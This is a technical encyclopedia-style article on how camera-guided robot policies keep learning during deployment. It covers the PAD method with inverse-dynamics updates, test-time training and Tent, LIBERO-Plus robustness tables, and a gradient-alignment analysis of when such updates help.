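# Self-supervised adaptation of visual policies during deployment

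## What a visual policy is and why a changed picture breaks it

Self-supervised adaptation during deployment is a family of methods that help a camera-guided machine keep working well after its surroundings change in appearance. The machine runs a *policy*, a neural network that maps observations to actions, and a visual policy's observations are mainly camera images. Engineers usually train the network in a simulator or on recorded demonstrations, then fix its parameters and deploy it. If the lighting, colours or camera position later differ from those in training, a policy that worked well may fail almost completely, even though the task is the same. Adaptation methods keep adjusting the parameters while the machine works, deriving the training signal from its own images and actions.

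In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) trained a policy in simulation to push a cube to a marked spot on a table, then ran it on a real Kinova Gen3 arm with one camera filming the scene. At every time step, the policy receives one colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. Its first part, the *encoder*, turns the image into features, a list of numbers that summarises it. The second part, the *control head*, turns the features into an action. In symbols, π(s) = π_a(π_e(s)), where s is the image, π_e the encoder and π_a the head. The design doesn't give any feature a fixed meaning, so whether one tracks the cube's position or the brightness of the tabletop depends on what happened to work in training.

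An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the arm's starting pose until the time runs out. Reinforcement learning assigns each step a number, the *reward*, which here might rise as the cube nears the mark. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the average return. Imitation learning uses no rewards and adjusts the parameters until the policy's actions match those in human demonstrations. For manipulation tasks, researchers mostly report a *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task.

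### One task, two pictures

A *visual distribution shift* is a change from training in the images a policy receives, while the task stays the same. If x is the physical arrangement of the arm, cube and table, the image is a function of x, s = g(x), and a separate rule, p(x′ | x, a), gives the next arrangement after action a. A visual shift changes g but not p. Examples include a new tablecloth, a person walking past in the background, evening sun, a smeared lens and a bumped tripod. A heavier cube or a wet table changes p instead, so the pushes the policy learned are wrong even if its encoder processes the image correctly.

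The distinction matters because under a purely visual shift, the action the policy learned for each physical arrangement is still the right one, so the control head is still good. If the encoder could turn the new images into the old features, the arm would push as before, and most methods in this field try to make it do this. Camera movement is harder to handle. The physics is unchanged, but a direction in the image now corresponds to a different direction on the table. The cube may also be out of view, which adjusting parameters can't fix.

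Suppose every training image showed a grey table. An encoder that finds the cube by its contrast with grey then reaches the same training loss as one that finds it by shape, so training does not favor the second. When a red cloth covers the table, the features take values that never occurred in training, and nothing has constrained the control head's output for those values. Errors also compound, because one bad push leaves the arm in a pose the training data did not cover, which makes the next image even less like the training images.

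### Vision-language-action models and action chunks

Many recent manipulation policies are *vision-language-action (VLA) models*, large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *ResWAM* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as also taking the robot's joint readings and returning an *action chunk*, the next H actions at once. The robot carries these out before it queries the model again.

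The robot often executes only part of the chunk before replanning. The model in *Flex-π* (2026) predicts 32 actions and, in simulation, replans after 10. On the real robot it executes all 32, so it plans from a new image only once every 1.07 seconds. On that schedule, the pushing arm could move for a full second based on one misread image.

### How much damage a shift does

LIBERO is a simulated set of 40 tabletop tasks on which good VLA models succeed well over 90% of the time. Its standard evaluation has no real split between training and test conditions, so those scores leave robustness open. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the scenes one factor at a time and ran ten open models through them. Four of their seven factors are visual shifts in the sense above: camera viewpoint, lighting, background texture and sensor noise. The other three change the robot's starting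 pose, the wording of the instruction and the layout of the objects. Success rates (%) for five of the models under the visual factors were these:

| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
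| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 |

Of the four changes, moving the camera did the most harm. Fei and colleagues call their perturbations modest, and some are, but they place the camera up to twice as far away as it was originally and at widely different angles around the scene. The second and third rows show how much a camera on the robot's wrist helps. The benchmark moves only the outside camera, so the wrist view keeps its usual geometry. The wrist view also changes less under new lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With both views black, success fell to nearly zero.

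The models performed almost as well when the instruction was rewritten, apparently because several of them barely used it. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with the instruction left blank, and success dropped almost to zero when the instruction named a different object. The models coped with extra clutter but not with a displaced target, which suggests that they had memorised positions. Combined shifts also did more harm than their separate effects would predict. This is a problem for a robot in a real room, where the light and the background tend to change together.

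Two later findings affect how these scores should be interpreted. The first is a fault in the benchmark's released code, which appended identifiers from the file name to the instruction in tests that were meant to leave the instruction unchanged. *Flex-π* gives scores before and after a fix, with the same weights on the same tasks. Fast-WAM rose from 49.0% to 70.8% overall, while π0.5, a successor to π0, rose only from 84.7% to 85.7%. *ELMO* (2026) describes the same stray text and removes it. Part of the apparent visual fragility therefore came from the altered instructions, at least in models that attend to them. Nobody has established which version of the code produced each published score.

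The second is that newer models do far better. *CogACT2* (2026) reports 94.6% overall and 91.1% under camera changes, without any training on the altered scenes, so the drops reported in 2025 do not hold for all VLA models. The overall score is also only a rough measure of visual robustness. It pools all 10,030 altered tasks, and *DIVA* (2026) counts 3,087 that vary only the starting pose or the instruction.

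Policies also differ in which changes hurt them most. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a model that reverses the pattern in most of the table, scoring 77.2% under camera changes but 53.5% under new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds. The very small policies in *MINERVA* (2026) reach about 95% on LIBERO but never more than 6.5% under altered lighting. Raising the parameter count to five million helped with new objects but left the lighting score unchanged, which is about what one would expect if the encoder had memorised the look of the training scenes.

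There is less evidence from real robots. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 had an average progress score of 0.73 on moving ingredients under standard conditions, 0.53 under red light, and 0.10 under green light or against a new background. The same paper lists π0.5 at 96.9% for lighting and 94.6% for background on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus, so a good score in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. But each real-robot figure comes from three trials, which is barely enough to tell whether a change in lighting or background raises or lowers the score, let alone by how much. On a bowl-stacking task, the same model scored higher under coloured light than without it.

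### Learning without a reward

The obvious repair is to continue reinforcement learning in the new setting, but that requires a reward. In a simulator, the cube's distance from the mark is a number in memory, and a line of code turns it into a reward. On a real table, someone would have to install sensors or write a separate vision system to measure that distance, and the vision system would be exposed to the same evening sun. Hansen and colleagues note that a reward that was easy to write for training may take substantial engineering to compute during deployment.

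A *self-supervised objective* is a training loss whose targets come from the data itself. For each move, the arm has the image before it, the command it sent and the image after. A network called an *inverse dynamics model* can therefore be trained to predict the command from the two images, because the correct answer is already recorded. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLA model that predicts a future image as part of choosing its action, and compares that prediction with the frame that later arrives. Every move supplies signals like these without extra labelling. However, they don't show whether the cube reached the mark, so an encoder may get better at the self-supervised task without getting better at pushing.

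Designers can respond to visual shift in three broad ways. They can train for invariance, for example by *domain randomization*, which means training in many randomly altered versions of a simulator so that the policy learns to ignore the alterations. They can convert each image into something like a training image before passing it to a *frozen policy*, one whose parameters no longer change. Or they can keep updating the policy during use, which is called *deployment-time adaptation*.

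The first is the default across machine learning. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) describes the common practice as widening the training distribution in the hope that it will contain the test distribution. This can work well. Fei and colleagues raised one model's score under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8% by fine-tuning it on altered scenes. Hansen and colleagues object that someone has to guess the changes beforehand. The real change can fall outside a range of randomization that is too narrow, while a range that is too wide requires a larger model and more data to fit all the variants. The objection is weaker now that models such as the one in *CogACT2* withstand changes they were not trained on, but it still holds for changes that nobody foresaw.

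### Where the idea came from

Deployment-time adaptation came to robotics from image recognition, where it is usually called test-time training or test-time adaptation. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that even one unlabelled test image gives a hint about the distribution it came from. The network is Y-shaped, with shared lower layers that feed two branches. One branch names the object, and the other solves a practice task in which it predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both branches are trained together on labelled images.

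At test time the label is missing, but the rotation is known because the program chose it. For each new image, the program computes the rotation error, adjusts the shared layers slightly to reduce it, and then names the object using the adjusted layers and the unchanged object branch. The standard version makes ten such adjustments per image and restores the original parameters before the next image. The online version makes one adjustment per image and keeps it, so the changes accumulate along the stream.

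Sun and colleagues compared this with the right control, a network with the same double training that stays fixed at test time. On small photographs with severe artificial corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, the online version often improved on the fixed network by more than 10% and never did worse by more than 0.2%. The gains on video frames were less consistent. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 22.4%, but accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%, presumably because an aeroplane in the sky has no obvious right way up. The practice task therefore has to suit the images. Sun and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of models, a condition under which a training step that reduces one loss also reduces the other.

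*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the second branch. It adapts an already trained classifier without access to the training data, by minimising the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one class, so minimising it makes the network more confident. This can help because confident predictions on corrupted images are more often correct.

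At each step, Tent first re-estimates the mean and spread of the network's internal features from the current batch of images, replacing the values from training. It then adjusts a scale and a shift for each feature channel to lower the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the other parameters stay fixed. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, the error fell from 40.8% with no adaptation to 14.3%. Re-estimating the means and spreads alone lowered it to 17.3%, so most of the improvement came from the part that involves no learning objective.

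Tent can also make a network less accurate. When Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. If a network is confident in a wrong answer, Tent makes it more confident in that answer. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, describes many successors to Tent and how entropy minimization can cause errors to build up.

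Neither recipe suits a robot without changes. Minimizing entropy requires a probability for each possible output, which a policy that emits continuous motor commands may not provide. It also requires a batch of varied images, because the loss on a single prediction can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the most likely class. A robot arm produces one frame at a time, almost identical to the last. Sun and colleagues shuffled their test images before the online runs to avoid order effects, but a robot has to process images in the order they arrive. Hansen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Sun's paper, applied the Y-shaped design to control in the first method of this kind for policies.

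### The main test beds

Four simulated test beds recur in the literature. DMControl (the DeepMind Control suite) and CRLMaze, a navigation task built on the video game Doom, both predate the VLA models. A third, SimplerEnv, recreates real robot set-ups in a simulator and comes from a 2024 paper by Xuanlin Li and colleagues, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*.

| Test bed | Task | What changes in the picture | Score |
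|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl, altered | Moving simple simulated bodies: walking, balancing a pole, catching a ball | Random colours, video backgrounds, distracting objects | Return per episode |
| CRLMaze | First-person navigation | Wall and floor textures, lighting | Return per episode |
| LIBERO-Plus | Tabletop manipulation from written instructions | Camera, lighting, background, noise (plus three non-visual factors) | Success rate |
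| SimplerEnv | Manipulation with simulated copies of real robots | Rendered images in place of real ones; variants in lighting, background and table texture | Success rate |

For a method that learns during deployment, the amount of experience available matters as much as the kind of shift. LIBERO-Plus allows one trial per altered task. Under the limits that *Flex-π* uses for standard LIBERO, an episode lasts 220 to 520 steps depending on the group of tasks, so a model that replans every 10 steps makes 22 to 52 decisions per trial. By contrast, Sun and colleagues' online method was still improving after 50,000 images on its larger set of corrupted photographs.

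## The basic method of one self-supervised update per action

Hansen and colleagues presented Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD) at ICLR in 2021. After every action, PAD makes a small correction to the encoder, using a training signal from how the action changed the image. It is the founding result for visual policies that learn during deployment, although its networks were far smaller than the VLA models researchers now adapt.

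### One encoder with two heads

PAD gives the policy a second head, π_s, an inverse dynamics model that works on the encoder's features instead of the raw images. Write θ_e, θ_a and θ_s for the parameters of the encoder, the control head and the second head. If the robot sees image s, takes action a and then sees image s′, the loss is

L(θ_s, θ_e) = ℓ(a, π_s(π_e(s), π_e(s′)))

where ℓ measures the error of the estimate. For continuous commands, such as those of the pushing arm, ℓ is the mean squared error. For a short list of discrete actions it is the cross-entropy, which is large when the head gives a low probability to the action the robot took.

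The encoder has eight convolutional layers in most of the experiments. The two heads have separate parameters but the same design, with three more convolutional layers followed by four fully connected layers. On the DMControl tasks, the input is a stack of three consecutive frames instead of the single image used for the arm, which lets the network infer how fast things are moving.

Before deployment the simulator supplies rewards, so Hansen and colleagues train everything together by minimising

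J(θ_a, θ_e) + α L(θ_s, θ_e)

over all three sets of parameters. J is the reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the return rises, and α is a positive number that sets the weight of the second task. For DMControl and the arm, J comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The encoder's parameters appear in both terms, and the method depends on this. If each head had its own encoder, reducing L on the robot would leave the policy's actions exactly as they were.

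The self-supervised loss also shapes the features during training, so the adapting policy should be compared with the same two-headed network kept frozen, as in Sun and colleagues' image tests, rather than with a plain SAC policy. Hansen and colleagues include both baselines, and their frozen and adapting versions start from the same trained policy.

### The deployment loop

On the real table the robot has no reward and can't compute J, but it can still compute L. At each time step t, PAD takes one gradient step on the newest move and then picks the next action with the updated encoder:

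```
θ_e(t) = θ_e(t−1) − η ∂L/∂θ_e
θ_s(t) = θ_s(t−1) − η ∂L/∂θ_s
a(t)   = π_a(π_e(s(t)))      with encoder θ_e(t), control head θ_a
```

The step size is η. Written out as a procedure, one episode goes like this:

```
load the trained θ_e, θ_s, θ_a
s ← first image;  a ← π_a(π_e(s))
until the episode ends:
    carry out a and observe the next image s′
    make 32 randomly cropped copies of the move (s, a, s′)
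    L ← mean error of π_s(π_e(s), π_e(s′)) against a
    take one gradient step on θ_e and θ_s
    s ← s′;  a ← π_a(π_e(s))
```

Suppose the arm is over a red cloth and has just moved its gripper two centimetres to the left. The cloth's pattern distorts the encoder's features, so the second head predicts a move of only half a centimetre. The gradient of the squared error passes back through the second head into the encoder, and the update changes the encoder's filters so that the same two images would give a slightly more accurate prediction. The control head then uses features from the updated encoder. The update used no information about the cube's position, but the hope is that filters which again register the arm's motion properly will also register the cube properly.

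PAD keeps the control head fixed throughout. It updates the self-supervised head because the gradient has to pass through it anyway, though Hansen and colleagues found a negligible difference when they held it fixed too. Each episode starts from the trained weights. Within an episode, PAD doesn't penalize moving far from those weights or check whether an update helped.

PAD also does not store earlier images. Each update uses only the latest move, in 32 cropped versions, so the encoder follows the present scene closely. The drawback is that all 32 training examples share one correct answer.

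### Why the second head predicts actions

A forward model would instead predict the features after a move from the action and the features before it. Hansen and colleagues rejected this model because it has a trivial solution. Its loss would be ‖f(π_e(s), a) − π_e(s′)‖², where f is the predictor. If the encoder π_e outputs the same vector c for every image and f always outputs c, the loss is zero and the control head receives no information. Predicting the next image's pixels would avoid this, but they considered pixels too uncertain to predict well.

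An inverse model has no such shortcut. If the features are constant, the second head must predict the same action every time. Its best prediction is the average action, which leaves an error equal to the variance of the actions. This argument assumes a loss that covers many different actions, but a PAD update uses only one, so the second head could reduce the loss by shifting its output toward that action, whatever the images show. Making only one update per action limits the damage, and the next action is usually different. Since keeping the second head fixed made almost no difference, this probably wasn't a serious problem in Hansen and colleagues' tests.

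The case against forward prediction looks weaker now than it did in 2020. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) analysed a simplified linear version in which a matrix Φ produces the features and a second matrix P predicts the next ones. They found that training avoids the constant solution if P is always optimal for the current features and no gradient flows through the target features. When P is optimal, the current features can't explain any of the remaining prediction error. The change in Φ is then always at right angles to Φ (ΦᵀdΦ/dt = 0), so ΦᵀΦ stays constant. That matrix records the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them, so features that start out different can't merge. In simulations on randomly generated environments, the features started to line up when they dropped either condition.

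*MoVie* (2023) uses forward prediction during deployment to adapt to new camera views, updating the encoder while keeping the forward model frozen. An encoder that produced the same feature for every image would then give zero loss only if the frozen model predicted that no action would change that feature.

Inverse dynamics can also miss information the policy needs. To recover the arm's command, the encoder has to represent the arm's motion, but not the red disc that marks where the cube should go. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) gives a counterexample with two states that need different actions but differ only in something the agent can't control. An encoder that merges the two states still gets the best possible score on the inverse objective, yet a policy built on its features earns half the optimal return. The reward keeps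 such information in the features during PAD's training, but deployment uses only L, which doesn't penalize losing it.

### Random colours in simulation

For the DMControl tests, Hansen and colleagues trained each policy in one unaltered environment. They then changed the colours of the body, foreground and background, using a fixed set of 100 colours. For each of nine tasks, they trained ten policies with different random seeds and ran them from 100 random starting states. Returns on these tasks can reach 1,000.

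The table gives the mean return, and the last three columns also give the standard deviation across the ten seeds. "Frozen" is the two-headed policy without updates. "Forgotten" is a variant of PAD that discards each update after one step, and "PAD" is the normal method, which keeps its updates.

| Task | Plain SAC | Domain randomization | Frozen | Forgotten | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 414 | 594 | 406 ± 29 | 441 ± 16 | 468 ± 47 |
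| Walker, stand | 719 | 715 | 743 ± 37 | 727 ± 21 | 797 ± 46 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 592 | 647 | 585 ± 73 | 578 ± 69 | 630 ± 63 |
| Cartpole, balance | 857 | 867 | 835 ± 40 | 796 ± 37 | 848 ± 29 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 411 | 470 | 471 ± 75 | 490 ± 16 | 563 ± 50 |
| Finger, spin | 626 | 465 | 757 ± 62 | 767 ± 43 | 803 ± 72 |
| Finger, turn (easy) | 270 | 167 | 283 ± 51 | 321 ± 10 | 304 ± 46 |
| Cheetah, run | 154 | 145 | 121 ± 38 | 112 ± 35 | 159 ± 28 |
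| Reacher (easy) | 163 | 105 | 201 ± 32 | 241 ± 24 | 214 ± 44 |

PAD beats the frozen policy on all nine tasks, usually by a small margin. The average return rises from 489 to 532, or about 9%. The gain exceeds both versions' spread across seeds only on the two Walker tasks and Ball in cup. It equals the larger of the two spreads on Cheetah and is smaller than the larger spread on the other five tasks.

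Comparing a gain with the seed spread is a strict test, because the mean of ten seeds varies only about a third as much as a single seed does. Judged by the standard error instead, the gains on Walker, Ball in cup and Cheetah are probably real, and the other five could each be noise. But if the updates were as likely to hurt as to help, nine gains out of nine would happen only about once in 500 tries. So the average effect looks real but small, and the table is a poor guide to what the updates would do on any one new task. Each seed gives a matched pair, the same policy with and without updates, so the per-seed differences would be more informative than the two separate spreads in the published tables.

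The domain-randomization baseline is a SAC policy trained on 100 colours. Hansen and colleagues drew these from the same distribution as the test colours but with less variance, because training on the test distribution did not converge. PAD scores higher than this baseline on six of the nine tasks. On Walker walk, PAD's updates clearly helped, but training on varied colours in advance worked much better, scoring 594 to PAD's 468.

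Randomization did worse than plain SAC on five tasks, which is odd given how much the training and test colours overlapped. Its results also vary widely between seeds. On Finger spin the standard deviation is 314 around a mean of 465, so some of those policies had probably not learned the task properly. PAD's wins over them are therefore weak evidence of how it compares with a robust policy that trained well. The later benchmarks address that comparison.

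### Keeping the updates or forgetting them

The "Forgotten" column shows the results when updates don't accumulate. In this variant, the encoder adapts to the latest observation, the policy acts, and the weights then return to their trained values. The average return is 497, compared with 489 for the frozen policy and 532 for normal PAD. Most of the benefit therefore comes from accumulating many small updates in the same direction, since a single action provides little information about the new scene.

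Results vary by task. Forgetting scores higher than the frozen policy on five tasks and lower on four, and on Finger turn and Reacher it also scores higher than normal PAD. On Walker walk, a single step gives 35 of the 62 points gained.

A PAD policy starts each episode with no adaptation and improves as its updates accumulate, so a short task may end before they have much effect. PAD should therefore help more in longer episodes. Hansen and colleagues tested this by making episodes ten times as long on seven tasks, leaving out the two in which the agent works toward a goal. On Walker walk, PAD raised the return from 3,830 to 5,505, a gain of 44%, compared with 15% in episodes of normal length. PAD was ahead on six of the seven tasks and slightly behind on Cartpole balance, at 7,670 against 7,746.

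These results only partly support Hansen and colleagues' reading that the improvement grows with time. The percentage gain was larger in the long episodes on four tasks and smaller on the other three, and it exceeded the seed spread only on the two Walker tasks. Hansen and colleagues also read the results as a sign that the updates are stable.

They suggest that the encoder stays suited to the main task because deployment continues an objective it already learned alongside that task. But even episodes ten times as long are short compared with a policy's working life. In *A Geometric Perspective on Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation*, Bodnar, Hausman and colleagues (2020) ran the one-step update for 50,000 moves, over many episodes of changing colours, without resetting to the trained weights. Returns fell below those of the unadapted policy on all six tasks they tried.

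In the unaltered training environment, PAD scored almost the same as the frozen policy. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to the second head already predicting actions well there, which leaves little to correct. A robot can therefore leave the updates running without first working out whether its surroundings have changed.

### Video backgrounds and distracting objects

With videos playing in the background, the picture keeps changing while the policy adapts. PAD scored higher than the frozen policy on seven of eight tasks. The largest gain was on Finger spin, from 605 to 691. Cartpole balance was again the exception, falling from 691 to 687. Two of the seven gains were larger than both versions' spread across random seeds.

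Training on randomized colours prepared the policy poorly for video, where it did worse than plain SAC on five of the eight tasks. Hansen and colleagues suspect this is because video frames look unlike anything in the recoloured scenes, rather than because the video moves.

In the third kind of test, Hansen and colleagues placed coloured shapes that the body couldn't touch around the scene. They expected the second head to help even without updates, because an object that doesn't respond to actions is useless for predicting them, so the encoder doesn't need to represent it. The results on Ball in cup fit this well. Plain SAC scored 177, the frozen two-headed policy 482 and PAD 545. They correctly report a 208% improvement over SAC, but 305 of the 368 points gained came from training with the second head and 63 from adapting during use. Similarly, they report a 104% improvement over domain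 randomization on Finger spin with video, but the improvement over the frozen policy is 14%.

PAD improved performance on three of the five tasks with distracting objects, but no gain exceeded the spread across seeds. It lost four or five points on the two Cartpole tasks, where the objects had hardly affected any of the methods, so there was little lost performance to recover. Over all three kinds of change, PAD raised the mean return in 19 of 22 cases, and in five of those the gain exceeded the spread of both versions.

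### The real arm and changed physics

Hansen and colleagues used the Kinova arm to test the pushing task and a simpler one, in which the arm only has to reach the red disc. They did not calibrate the camera, and the arm moved only in a horizontal plane. The three settings were a default scene roughly like the simulation, a patterned tablecloth, and moving disco lights. Each policy made 25 attempts per setting, spread over five goal positions.

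A second set of tests went back to simulation and changed the physics of the pushing task. Each policy ran on 50 configurations per setting. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Test | Plain SAC | Domain randomization | Frozen | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, reach, default | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Real arm, reach, cloth | 48 | 80 | 56 | 80 |
| Real arm, reach, disco lights | 72 | 76 | 88 | 92 |
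| Real arm, push, default | 88 | 88 | 92 | 100 |
| Real arm, push, cloth | 60 | 64 | 64 | 88 |
| Real arm, push, disco lights | 60 | 68 | 72 | 84 |
| Simulated push, object's mass, size and friction | 66 | 64 | 72 | 82 |
| Simulated push, arm's mounting position | 68 | 58 | 86 | 84 |
| Simulated push, gripper speed | 70 | 68 | 70 | 78 |
| Simulated push, all of these | 56 | 50 | 48 | 76 |

On the real arm, one of the two largest gains was in pushing on the cloth, where the frozen policy succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts (64%) and PAD in 22 (88%). If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still appear in about one comparison in ten. The combined results from all six real settings are stronger evidence. The frozen policy succeeded in 118 of 150 attempts and PAD in 136, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. PAD did at least as well as the frozen policy in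 every setting.

The cloth changed the scene's appearance, but it also greatly increased the friction under the cube. All three real settings also differed a little from the simulator in the sizes and masses of objects and in how the arm responded to commands. The result shows that PAD helped with these changes combined, but doesn't separate the effect of the cloth's appearance from that of its friction. Reaching involves no sliding cube, so its rise from 56% to 80% on the same cloth is probably better evidence that PAD adapts to visual changes. Domain randomization also reached 80% there.

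Hansen and colleagues argue that updating the encoder could help with changed physics, even though the control head stays fixed, because an inverse dynamics model links the camera images to the arm's actions. If the gripper now moves half as far for a given command, the inverse dynamics head predicts too small a command, and the gradient pushes the encoder toward features that make the motion look larger. The control head might then choose better commands from those features, but this isn't guaranteed.

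The simulated tests give the idea some support. With every physical change made at once, success rose from 48% to 76% (24 to 38 of 50 attempts). With only the arm's mounting moved, it fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one attempt. These tests don't isolate physical changes, because an object of a different size or an arm mounted elsewhere also looks different. Later work treats changed physics as its own problem. *RoboAda* (2026) leaves the policy frozen and compares methods that adapt a separate model of how the robot's body responds to commands.

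Hansen and colleagues report an improvement in 31 of 36 environments. The 36 include four versions of the CRLMaze navigation task, where the second head predicted image rotations instead of actions. The five exceptions are three Cartpole cases, the moved mounting, and reaching in the default scene, where every method already succeeded every time. None of them is a serious failure. But a gain of seven points on Finger turn counts the same as the gain of 24 percentage points on the cloth, so the total shows how often PAD helped but very little about how much.

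### From small encoders to large models

PAD updates all the weights of its small encoder at every step, which is much less attractive for a VLA model. In *TTT-VLA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that neither PAD's design nor its conclusions transfer directly to such models. They update only a latent prompt, a small set of learned input vectors, using interaction data collected beforehand. When they tried updating the prompt online, it was unstable and tended to collapse. Park and colleagues also leave most of the model frozen, and they update only after collecting a batch of predicted and observed images. In *VANE*, Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) also adapt a prompt. They point out that an update changes the robot's next actions before anyone knows whether the update was good, a problem PAD's loop already has.

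## Which self-supervised task to use, and why it can repair a policy

PAD's updates help the arm push only if the encoder changes that improve action prediction also improve pushing. Gradients make this condition exact. Let l_s be the self-supervised loss, l_m the loss on the real task and θ the encoder's parameters. A small step of size η that lowers l_s changes l_m by approximately

−η ⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩

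The brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. *Gradient alignment* is how closely their directions match. A small update that lowers the self-supervised loss improves the policy if the inner product is positive and makes it worse if the inner product is negative.

### When a step is certain to help

Sun and colleagues begin with a small linear network. A matrix A turns the input x into features, and two vectors, v and u, turn the features into answers for the real task and the self-supervised task. Write e_m and e_s for the errors of those answers, target minus prediction. With squared-error losses, the inner product of the gradients with respect to A is

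e_m e_s (v · u) ‖x‖²

A step therefore helps if both heads are wrong in the same direction and weight the features similarly. Suppose the red cloth shrinks a feature that both heads use, so the network underestimates both the gripper's motion and its distance from the cube. An update that corrects the motion estimate also corrects the distance estimate.

Their general theorem assumes that l_m is convex in the parameters and β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. It also assumes that neither gradient is ever longer than G. If the inner product exceeds some positive ε on a given input, one step of size η = ε/(βG²) is certain to lower l_m on that input. The reason is that smoothness gives the bound

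l_m(θ − η∇l_s) ≤ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩ + ½βη²‖∇l_s‖²

With this step size, the inner-product term subtracts more than ε²/(βG²), and the last term adds back at most half of that. The argument doesn't use convexity, so the non-convexity of deep networks is not the main obstacle to applying it.

A bigger problem is that the theorem covers only one gradient step on one input. PAD keeps the updated encoder for the next image, where the gradients may no longer align, and each changed action changes which images come next. A robot's success depends on the whole episode, so a push that looks better now may leave the cube where later pushes are harder. The decline that Bodnar and colleagues found over 50,000 moves is compatible with the theorem, because a long run of updates can do harm even if the early ones helped.

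The robot can't check the condition either, since computing ∇l_m requires the missing reward. Developers could measure alignment beforehand in a simulator, but they would have to guess the visual changes in advance, and adaptation was supposed to make that guess unnecessary.

Sun and colleagues had labels for their test images, so they could measure alignment directly. Over 75 test sets (15 kinds of corruption at five severities), the correlation between the average inner product and the reduction in error was 0.93 for the standard method and 0.89 for the online one. This is strong support, but the inner product also grows with the lengths of the gradients, and badly corrupted images may produce both longer gradients and more errors to fix.

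Alignment is also worse when the self-supervised task has a shortcut. Most of the aeroplane frames that test-time training failed to help had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation regardless of what the picture shows.

### A repair with one parameter

A simple example is a cart on a straight track, with a camera that reports the cart's position x as a brightness o. In training, o = x. The encoder multiplies o by a gain w, so z = wo with w = 1, and the controller drives the cart until z reaches a target. Then the camera dims, so o = 0.5x. With a target of 4, the cart now stops at x = 8 instead of x = 4, because x = 8 is the only position where z equals 4.

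The inverse model predicts the action as the change in z. An action of 1 moves the cart by 1 and changes z by 0.5w, so the loss is (1 − 0.5w)² and its derivative is −(1 − 0.5w). With a step size of 1, each action updates the gain by

w ← w + (1 − 0.5w)

Each update halves the gap between the gain and 2, so the gain goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The cart would stop at 5.33 after one update, at 4.57 after two, and in the limit at 4, as it did before the camera dimmed. If the real task's loss is the squared position error, (z − x)², the gradients align at every step, because the loss's derivative, x²(0.5w − 1), has the same sign as the self-supervised derivative, 0.5w − 1.

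The repair is complete because the prediction head is fixed at the relation from training, one unit of z per unit of action, so the encoder has to restore that relation. If the head also has a trainable gain h, starting at 1, it predicts h times the change in z. The loss becomes (1 − 0.5hw)², which is zero whenever hw = 2. With small steps, h and w rise together and settle near 1.41, so the encoder outputs z = 0.71x and the cart stops at 5.66. Half of the correction has been made in the head instead of the encoder, and the updates stop because the loss is zero.

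PAD also updates its self-supervised head during deployment, but Hansen and colleagues saw almost no difference when they kept the head fixed. The encoder's first update is the same either way, and the weights may have changed too little in one episode for a difference to show.

A constant offset is worse because it doesn't affect the loss. If the camera outputs o = x + 1, then z is too high by 1 before and after every move, so the change in z still equals the action. The loss and its gradient are therefore already zero, and the cart stops at 3 however long it keeps updating. Giving the encoder an adjustable offset wouldn't help, because that also cancels in the difference. Bumping a camera slightly sideways has roughly this effect, since everything in the image shifts by a similar amount while motion stays nearly unchanged.

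### Action prediction, rotation and contrastive learning

Hansen and colleagues compared inverse dynamics with two tasks that use only images. One was the rotation task from image recognition. The other was CURL, a form of contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give two random crops of the same frames similar features, and to give other frames different ones. The mean returns over the nine recoloured DMControl tasks were these:

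| Self-supervised task | Frozen | Updated | Tasks improved by updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | 489 | 532 | 9 of 9 |
| Contrastive learning (CURL) | 444 | 458 | 5 of 9 |
| Rotation | 412 | 409 | 4 of 9 |

Inverse dynamics also produced the best policy before any update, scoring 45 points higher than contrastive learning. Updating added about as much, 43 points. On Reacher, however, contrastive learning with updates scored 378 and inverse dynamics 214. Hansen and colleagues argue that inverse dynamics suits motor control because, unlike the other two tasks, it connects images to actions.

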